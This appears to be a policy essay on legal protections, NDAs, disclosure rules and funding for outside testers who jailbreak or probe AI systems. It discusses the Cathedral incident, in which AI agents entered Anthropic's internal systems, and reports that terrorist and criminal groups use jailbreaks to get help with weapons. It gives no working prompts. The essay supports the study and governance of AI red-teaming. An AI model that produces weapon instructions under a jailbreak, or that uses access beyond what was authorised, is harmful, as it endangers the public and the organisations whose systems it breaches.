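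Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Since 2019, the Act has expressly counted journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. An academic who jailbreaks a model and saves its instructions for making a bomb is therefore safer than a hobbyist who does the same, because the hobbyist would have to convince a court that her excuse was reasonable.

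### Testing in Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a program or data without authorisation. Parliament gave security researchers no special defence when it passed the Act. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one.

EU countries have their own hacking laws, which must meet common minimum standards under a 2013 directive. According to the directive's preamble, breaking terms of service should not by itself make someone a criminal, which is close to the Justice Department's policy. Belgium went further in 2023 and allowed people to look for security flaws without the owner's consent, as long as they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity agency.

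The EU has also given some AI testers a form of protection that US law lacks. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train their models on the evaluators' work without permission.

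The companies also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days

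OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

These terms address both lawsuits and account bans, and make access free for testers. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish. A volunteer who jailbreaks a model without applying gets no protection from the Code. The Code also covers only the most powerful models, those the EU considers capable of causing large-scale harm.

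### The proposed safe harbours

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises to anyone who tests their products in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Klyman and colleagues.

A company offering the *legal* safe harbour would promise not to sue or threaten testers who follow its disclosure rules. It would also declare their research "authorized" under the CFAA, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a tester, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

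A company protects a tester more by declaring her research authorised than by promising not to sue, because the promise restrains only the company. The declaration would also help her if she were prosecuted, since accessing a computer with permission is not a crime under the CFAA.

The *technical* safe harbour would protect a tester's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, and would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might be bad for business.

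In return, testers would have to stay within the agreed systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A tester who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

Protecting accounts is the harder of the two promises to keep, because a careful tester and a criminal may send a chatbot the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve testers in advance and give them traceable access keys, or companies could let suspended testers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Advance approval prevents suspensions, but an organisation responsible for any misuse of its keys will probably prefer people it already knows. Appeals would help unaffiliated volunteers more, but only after they had lost their accounts.

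Companies might worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Klyman and colleagues answer that the safe harbour protects only people who can show they followed strict rules, so a criminal who used a jailbreak would gain nothing from it. They also argue, less convincingly, that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". That claim is too strong, since a tester might leak a dangerous jailbreak or have it stolen.

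### Who decides whether a tester acted in good faith?

Anthropic and Meta promised in 2024 not to sue security researchers who acted in good faith, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had done so. Longpre and colleagues say that removing this discretion is the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

They object partly because the company may be biased when it decides whether a tester deserves protection, since her findings may embarrass it or upset its customers. They also object that the tester can't predict the decision. With a safe harbour, she is supposed to know before she starts that she will be safe if she follows certain rules. If the company can decide afterwards that she acted in bad faith, she may follow every rule and still have to fear a lawsuit. Under the proposal, she could defend her conduct in court by pointing to the published rules.

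The company's concern is reasonable, because no list of rules can anticipate every kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic kept the phrase "final and sole discretion" in its bounty rules of May 2026, but it also says there that it will generally presume good faith if a tester follows its guidelines. That should reassure most testers, though it is less reassuring for one who disagrees with Anthropic about whether she followed them.

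### Which companies have adopted what?

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by widening its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It is unclear whether the second phrase protects a hobbyist with no university post. Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that several other companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them.

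In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that companies can adopt. The terms are similar to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A company that adopts them treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it, waives conflicting terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else makes a claim against her. The terms cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne already had a similar "Gold Standard" for ordinary security research, but it was unclear whether this covered tests of a model's behaviour.

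Anthropic does not appear to have adopted the new terms by May 2026. HackerOne's record for its bounty that month lists neither the AI safe harbour nor the Gold Standard, although the older disclosure programme that Anthropic had just closed had the Gold Standard. The bounty has its own safe harbour, in which Anthropic promises not to take legal action. Unlike the 2024 proposal, this safe harbour doesn't declare the research authorised, waive any terms of service or offer testers help if others bring claims against them.

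The table shows what companies have offered. Except for Anthropic's, the entries date from 2024.

| Company | Protection for testers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security research and academic research on model safety | Unclear which activities qualify |
| Anthropic | Promise not to sue over security research that follows its bounty rules | Excludes jailbreaks; Anthropic alone judges good faith |
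| Meta | Safe harbour for security research | Excludes jailbreaks; Meta alone judges good faith |
| Google | Legal protection for security research | Excludes other safety research |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and adversarial attacks, if the tester discloses flaws properly | No explicit legal promise |
| Midjourney and Inflection | None | |

Anthropic asks volunteers to send it jailbreaks by e-mail, but its safe harbour does not cover jailbreaks. A volunteer who sends one may be giving Anthropic proof that she broke its terms of service. Anthropic would have little to gain from punishing her, and doing so would discourage other reports, but it hasn't promised not to.

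### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security company Cathedral said it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems under Anthropic's bounty, and Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules. Four former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The dispute became public on 26 October, when the *Washington Post* reported on a draft of Cathedral's findings.

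According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Cathedral's AI agents broke into Anthropic through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Cathedral said this took less than 12 hours. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. Both statements may be true if Cathedral counted only the time it spent on the successful route.

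The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the files that make up its models.

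An Anthropic spokesperson said that "our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic shut off the access the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also stopped using the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s report.

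Anthropic complained that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security and had broken the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). It had also told the software suppliers about the flaws and did not name them publicly.

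Cathedral's reply does not answer the complaint about disclosure, because a tester can look at very little data and still leave out part of what she did. The company whose systems she entered needs a full account to tell her activity from a real intruder's and to be sure it has closed every route. But Anthropic has not said publicly what Cathedral left out, so outsiders cannot judge whether the omission was serious.

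The rules that Anthropic published in May help only a little. Testers must report any data they see by accident, but the rules do not expressly require a complete log of the test. The rules are stricter about data than Cathedral's defence suggests, because they bar testers from reading any communications on Anthropic's systems except by accident. If Cathedral's agents deliberately opened Slack messages to prove that they could, keeping the number small would not have been enough to comply. Cathedral has a better case if the messages appeared before anyone could stop the agents. Such accidents may become more common as testers hand the work to AI agents, which can open many files before a person notices.

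Both companies have a stake in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and ifeng.com reports that three federal agencies had recently hired it. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its public dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has a reason to play down a break-in. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*, concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said outside software creates risks for every company, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

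### When a tester leaves the agreed scope

In its older disclosure programme, Anthropic expressly excluded systems run by other companies, including its own suppliers, and told testers to follow those companies' disclosure rules instead. That exclusion would have settled one question about the Cathedral case, but the May 2026 bounty rules that replaced the older ones omit it and refer only to testing "Anthropic's systems". A tester might reasonably think that this includes the personnel records Anthropic keeps in rented software, although it would be just as reasonable for Anthropic to say that it owns the records but not the software.

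If a tester gets into such records through a flaw in a payroll company's software, Anthropic can agree not to sue her over its own data, but it cannot waive the payroll company's rights. That company owns the computers and has other customers whose data she might have put at risk, so it could sue her under the CFAA even if Anthropic paid her a bounty. Terms like HackerOne's would oblige Anthropic to support her, which might help in court but would not stop the lawsuit.

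The Justice Department's policy would still protect her from federal charges if she had tried to avoid harm, because it doesn't depend on whose computer she tested. Her safest course is to check whether the payroll company has its own disclosure programme before she tests its software. If she discovers halfway through that she has left Anthropic's systems, she should stop and report what she has found to both companies.

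A tester who breaks the company's rules can also lose the company's protection. Anthropic's promise covers only research that, in its "sole determination", is a good-faith effort to follow the policy. If Anthropic decided that a tester had hidden part of her work, it could sue her for the break-in, and she could no longer rely on the bounty as permission. The 2024 proposal might not protect her either, because it also requires testers to stay within the agreed systems and to stop when they find other people's data. But she could ask a court to decide whether she had met those conditions.

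Anthropic publicly criticised Cathedral, but there is no report that it took Cathedral to court. OpenAI paid Hacktron and then hired it, although the firm had reached OpenAI's systems through a forum that the bounty's rules excluded. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) nevertheless describes the work as part of a bug-hunting programme. Hacktron's quick report gave OpenAI good reason to be lenient, but OpenAI was free to decide otherwise.

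Companies whose business is breaking into AI firms' systems can plan for that uncertainty. Cathedral had raised $160 million from investors, so it could afford to defend itself in court. A volunteer who made the same mistake might owe a lawyer more than any bounty would have paid her, even if she won the case.

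## Who is allowed to learn what testers find?

A tester can also sign away her freedom to talk about her work. To enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's private bounty for biological jailbreaks, she must first accept a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which binds her even if the company never pays her. A volunteer who finds the same jailbreak on her own can tell anyone she likes, but she may not know whom to tell, and publishing it could help someone build a weapon.

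### What the NDAs cover

OpenAI's NDA for its April 2026 GPT-5.5 contest covered "communications" as well as prompts, answers and findings. This matters most when the two sides disagree. If OpenAI rejects a report, the tester can't publish the rejection and ask other experts whether it was fair.

Participants need Anthropic's consent to discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". They also may not disclose the test questions, the classifiers, the models they attack or the names of other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, and it decides what the public learns and when. Its papers on classifiers, for example, report how many serious flaws bounty hunters found.

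One of the programme's aims is to collect jailbreaks that are already public. Read literally, the rules would stop a participant from discussing a technique she had seen on social media without Anthropic's consent, though anyone else could discuss it freely. Anthropic would probably consent if she asked.

The problem is bigger when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs do not clearly allow a tester to warn a second company. Suppose she finds a jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty, then finds that it also works on Google's Gemini. She found the Gemini flaw on her own, but she can't describe it to Google without revealing the one in Claude.

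For ordinary security bugs, Anthropic takes the opposite approach. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. In its 2026 bounty rules for security bugs, Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty, asking why researchers should promise silence for the chance to report a company's flaws when the company may not even pay them. One reason is that the private bounties offer up to $50,000 and, at Anthropic, free access to the model. For some testers that is a fair exchange, but the people a warning might have helped have no say in whether testers agree to stay silent.

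### Deadlines in software disclosure

In ordinary software, many researchers follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately and give the company a deadline to fix it, often 90 days. They then publish the flaw, even if the company has done nothing. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry and gives researchers some influence, even if they have no money or lawyers.

A flaw may affect many companies, and the finder may not know all of them. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken in reports of such flaws, passed them to the affected companies and helped to arrange repairs. It also publishes the results, so no single company can keep a flaw secret forever.

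Anthropic sets deadlines when its AI finds flaws in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will cut the usual limit from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic may allow another 14 days if the software's maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for seven days. If the maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will refer the flaw to an outside coordinator and publish when the time runs out.

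The table compares these terms with those that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to people who find flaws in their own products.

| Type of finding | Can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell another affected company? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological jailbreak, OpenAI's private bounty | Not under the NDA | Unclear | None announced |
| Biological jailbreak, Anthropic's private bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Apparently only with consent | None |
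| Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes | No fixed date |
| Security bug in Anthropic's systems | Yes, after Anthropic confirms the timing | Yes | No fixed date |
| Flaw that Anthropic finds in other software | Yes | Yes | Usually 90 days, falling to 30 or 45 in 2027 |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure, not because those jailbreaks are less dangerous. Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme after the US government's action against Fable 5, when it badly needed to show that it could handle jailbreak reports.

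Computer security and biology also differ in who can use the details of a flaw. Thousands of companies defend their own computers and can use early news of an attack method. Few people outside governments and laboratories could do much with the details of a biological jailbreak except misuse them. This is a reason to keep those details confidential, but not to forbid a tester from saying she once found a jailbreak that no longer works.

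### Which secrets protect the public?

Criminals can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. If testers posted their techniques online, these groups would not need to find their own.

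Anthropic's draft severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model and may take a long time to fix. A strict deadline would be riskier for these than for most software bugs. If a researcher publishes an unrepaired flaw in a web browser, users can switch to another browser, but the likely victims of a biological jailbreak can't protect themselves by switching chatbots, because the danger comes from someone else's use of the jailbroken one.

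Companies also have good reason to hide their test questions. Testers who knew them in advance could prepare tricks that worked on those questions and little else. A developer could train its model to refuse the test questions and appear to have solved the whole problem. An amateur may also learn from the questions what an expert would ask.

These arguments support keeping the exact prompts secret until the flaw is fixed, and perhaps for longer, since an old jailbreak may still work on another company's model, either as it is or with a small change. Dangerous answers should stay secret permanently, because instructions for making a weapon still work after the chatbot has stopped giving them. Test questions should stay secret for as long as the company uses them.

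Once a company has fixed a universal jailbreak, it has a much weaker case for stopping the tester from saying that she found it, when she reported it and how long the fix took. Attackers learn almost nothing from these facts, while customers and officials could use them to compare companies. Whether she may also describe the technique in general terms is harder to decide, because the description might show attackers where to look. The company could check it for dangerous details before publication, as long as it had to respond by a deadline and could not object merely because the description was embarrassing.

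Public safety also doesn't justify withholding a jailbreak from other companies whose models it affects. Until they know about it, their models stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so it would be sensible to send the report only to a named security contact at each company.

In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the fixes. But Anthropic would decide which jailbreaks were significant, and it has published no exception to its biology bounty's NDA for testers who want to approach officials themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all such NDAs to include this exception.

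After the suspension of Fable 5, which followed a report of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, companies may be nervous about letting testers go straight to the government. If every tester could do so, companies might face more incidents like this. But the government can hardly judge a company's account of a jailbreak if the tester who found it isn't allowed to talk to officials.

Permanent secrecy may also drive testers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that readers of the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticised the GPT-5.5 contest's NDA. One, who worked on closely related subjects, wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum commenters may not be typical, so their comments don't show how many testers refuse to sign. But a skilled person who stays out of the bounty can still look for jailbreaks, and has no agreement with the company about when to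 publish them.

### When the company is the only judge

Secrecy also makes it harder to check how companies grade the reports they receive. Software makers normally assess the flaws in their own products. When Anthropic finds a bug in someone else's program and disagrees with the maintainer about its severity, it usually accepts the maintainer's view. But it still intends to publish the bug, so other people can examine it and judge for themselves. In the private jailbreak bounties, only the company and the tester see the evidence, and the tester may not talk about it.

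Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the companies' unpublished standards differ, so one may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another hardly reacts to it. They propose that companies publish their standards and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics, so outsiders would notice if it did this often.

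Statistics on appeals might cover too few cases to show much. In the four bounties Anthropic described in January 2026, testers found 21 high-risk flaws, and presumably they would have appealed over only a few. Publishing a short explanation of each decision, without the dangerous details, would be more informative than a total.

Existing outside assessments do not fill the gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. For risk assessment, the institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounties but got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for them, so the grade must depend largely on other things.

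### Why might a company ignore a report?

Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he told xAI about Grok's chemical weapon instructions. He had no bounty NDA to stop him from publishing, but doing so might have given the jailbreak to people who wanted such a weapon. That risk makes it hard for a responsible person to use the usual threat in software disclosure, which is to publish when the deadline passes.

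He and Gleave say they have sometimes had to contact people they knew inside a company to get attention for a jailbreak. FAR.AI has plenty of these contacts, but a student who finds a jailbreak probably has none.

A company may leave a jailbreak report unanswered because it has too few people, or because it fears lawsuits, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect. If it never investigates the report, it creates fewer documents that a victim could use to show negligence.

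However, an ignored e-mail is still evidence that the company was warned, because the sender has a copy and the automated reply shows that the message arrived. In court, a warning that nobody read could look worse than one that led engineers to investigate and try to fix the flaw. Fear of lawsuits therefore better explains why a company would avoid opening a reporting channel than why it would ignore a report it had already received.

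OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability, which suggests that it worries about lawsuits, though it later withdrew its support. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Yet both companies pay for biological jailbreaks. If fear of liability determined whether companies accept such reports, we would expect OpenAI to be among those that refuse them. OpenAI may feel safer receiving the reports because of its NDA, but a contract between OpenAI and a tester would not necessarily keep the reports out of court.

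### Confidentiality with an end date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but make them narrower. Testers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable time had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies at any point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want companies to accept reports all year round and on more kinds of harm, including cyberattacks.

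A company could adopt these terms by rewriting one document, but as of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done so for biological jailbreaks. Anthropic's cyber programme went further by requiring no NDA, but it paid nothing, so testers had to choose between a chance of payment and the freedom to discuss what they found.

OpenAI's programme is now permanent, so the complaint about contests that closed after a month or two no longer applies to it. It still covers only biological risks and some models. OpenAI planned to cover only GPT-5.6 after a transition period, so someone who broke an older model that people were still using might have to report the flaw elsewhere.

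### One report for every affected company

Many testers can't work out where to send a report, so they never get as far as arguing about an NDA. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, government bodies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, had 53. Only two of the 12 systems had a question about whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to, which a company needs to know to judge how urgent the flaw is.

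According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), someone who wants to warn a dozen organisations may need a day or more just to fill in the forms. A volunteer would do this paperwork unpaid, in addition to the testing.

The idea of a shared form came from a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. Participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and his co-authors developed these proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They then built FLARE-AI, a free online tool, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

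A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, since even sending the evidence may be a crime. Other users have to fill in six fields and can add more detail. FLARE-AI then suggests companies, databases and government agencies that should receive the report, and the user chooses among them. She can also download the report and send it herself.

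Testers could report a flaw to CERT/CC, whose experts review the report and, if they think it necessary, contact every developer and supplier whose product may have the same flaw. They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue that security teams around the world use to track software bugs. Jailbreaks may not fit that catalogue easily, because it is often hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are distinct.

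When FLARE-AI opened on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Longpre and colleagues had tried early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws. They had not yet measured whether the tool led to more reports or faster repairs. A company can ignore a FLARE-AI report as easily as an e-mail, and people who have signed an NDA still need permission to submit a bounty finding through FLARE-AI.

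Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but every recipient still gets a copy. A tester with a biological jailbreak would be wise to leave the dangerous answers out of the report, as Barton-Cooper did when he wrote to xAI, and share them only with someone who needs them to confirm the flaw.

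Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation with much wider duties. It would check who the testers were, grade their jailbreaks, and notify governments and all affected companies at the same time. After an agreed period of secrecy, it would help testers publish and pay them from a fund the companies contributed to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took. FLARE-AI and CERT/CC already do part of this. The grading would be harder to arrange, because the organisation would need weapons experts and secure storage, and the companies would have to accept its decisions.

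### The government's clearinghouse

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a national clearinghouse to collect reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury was to work with other agencies and with companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Steptoe.

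Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that AI finds, rather than flaws in AI models. The order refers to "software vulnerabilities" and does not mention jailbreaks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme would concentrate on open-source software, whose maintainers were struggling with large numbers of AI-generated reports. Anyone could report a flaw through VINCE, the online system that Carnegie Mellon runs with the government and that FLARE-AI also uses.

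Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which launched the screening tool with the Treasury, says it supplements companies' own programmes. A volunteer could try sending a jailbreak, but the order does not require officials to treat it as a software flaw or an AI company to respond.

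Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much even for ordinary software, though the programme might help organisations decide what to repair first. The programme also relied on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. As of July, the law was due to expire at the end of September, and the government wanted Congress to renew it for ten years. If it lapsed, companies worried about lawsuits would have less reason to share what they know.

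According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA would launch a separate reporting system, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, and all reports to CISA would have to go through it after 17 November. People could still use the old system to reach CERT/CC. A FLARE-AI report sent there might therefore reach CERT/CC but not CISA, unless someone submitted it again.

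### Sharing between companies

AI companies can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats and flaws, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example. This is the most developed arrangement for getting jailbreaks to other AI companies. In February 2026, the forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and that the forum planned to try sharing with AI companies outside it.

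Longpre and colleagues, however, found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors. Both accounts may be correct, because the forum keeps its exchanges confidential and has not said how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement. In a May 2026 briefing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that legal worries still deter some companies.

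The agreement is between companies, so it gives testers no right to have their findings passed on, or to know whether they have been. A tester under an NDA could ask Anthropic to warn Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. If Anthropic didn't answer, she would have to risk breaking the NDA to warn Google herself.

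## Who should pay for finding flaws?

Flaws in an AI product cost money whether or not anyone looks for them. Testing takes time and computing power, and a flaw that nobody finds may later hurt someone who never used the product. The table lists the main costs and who usually bears them today.

| Cost | Who usually bears it now |
|---|---|
| Testers' time | The company, for staff and contractors; the testers themselves, for volunteer work and failed bounty hunts |
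| Access to models | The company, for testers it invites; everyone else pays the normal price |
| Checking reports | The company, or the volunteers who maintain open-source software |
| Repairs | The company, and also its users if the repair blocks harmless requests |
| Legal exposure | The tester, unless the company or the law protects her |
| Harm from flaws nobody found | The victims, and the company if it loses customers or a lawsuit |

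The reason to pay for testing and repair is to prevent harm. Spending another $1,000 on them is worthwhile if it prevents more than $1,000 of harm. But it matters who pays, because people seldom spend enough of their own money to prevent harm to strangers.

### Companies

AI companies are the obvious candidates. They earn the revenue from a product, decide when to release it and control the repairs.

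In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals will use a jailbreak to do $1 million of damage. The company could find and close the jailbreak for $200,000, while the likely victims would have to spend $5 million to protect themselves. If the victims bear the loss, they will do nothing, since protection costs five times as much as the damage. If the company bears the loss, it will spend the $200,000, and society will be $800,000 better off.

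Economists call the victims' loss an external cost, or externality, a cost that a business imposes on people outside its dealings, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. If the jailbreak would cost the company only $100,000 in lost customers, the company saves money by leaving it open. Companies also know more than outsiders about the risks they create but may spend too little on investigating them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which takes the point from the economist Steven Shavell.

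The criminals are to blame, as a company could point out, but the police may never catch them, and few could repay $1 million. Under Calabresi's principle, the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it cheaply, who may not be the person who most deserves punishment.

Lawsuits may not be enough, though, because victims may be unable to prove which chatbot a criminal used, and a large enough attack could do more damage than the company could pay for. A company that expects to avoid paying for some of the damage will test too little. That is a reason to make companies pay for testing in advance.

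The same principle leaves some of the burden with testers. A tester can easily avoid reading a stranger's e-mail by attacking her own test account, so it makes sense for her to bear the legal risk if she attacks the stranger's account instead. Volunteers may also be able to find jailbreaks most cheaply, since some of them search for fun. But the company decides whether to look for flaws before release and how fast to fix them, so it should pay to have them found, and it can buy that work from whoever does it most cheaply.

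Companies will pass some of the cost on to customers. This is reasonably fair, because the people who use a product would help pay for making it safe, and products that needed more testing would tend to cost more.

### Can a tester stay independent of the company that pays her?

A tester who relies on a company for her income may hesitate to embarrass it. The best-known warning comes from finance, where banks paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis to rate the securities the banks were selling. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and the securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

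The crisis doesn't prove that the payments caused the bad ratings, because many people who received no such payments also misjudged the housing market. A change in how one agency charged for ratings provides better evidence. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings when it charged investors and Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those that brought in higher fees.

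AI evaluators face similar pressure. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. The developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some outside evaluators had funding from developers whose models they helped assess.

Even an evaluator who takes no money needs access to the model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side" (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes today's evaluators as dependent on the companies' goodwill, and proposes making their access and finances secure regardless of what they find.

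In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such evaluators can check live internal systems that most outsiders never see. But they have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues report existing tensions over what evaluators may publish.

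Bounties create a different conflict of interest from credit ratings. Rating agencies won business by giving high ratings, but a bounty hunter is paid only if she finds a flaw, so she has no reason to go easy on the company and may even exaggerate the flaw. She is still not fully independent, because the company decides which flaws count, how serious they are and when she may talk about them. A tester on a retainer, a regular fee for being available, is closer to a rating agency because she wants the company to renew her contract.

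Kalkar and colleagues would not let evaluators earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. That rule is sensible for people who judge whether a product is safe, but it would be bad for people searching for unknown flaws, who need a reason to keep looking. A company or fund could pay the searchers for each flaw they find and pay a separate judge a fixed fee to rate it.

The general remedy is to make companies pay for testing without letting them choose the testers. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests this can work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial in which some factories had auditors assigned at random. A central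 fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund. A pollution measurement is also easier to repeat than a search for unknown jailbreaks. Even so, the trial is good evidence that company money doesn't have to corrupt a test.

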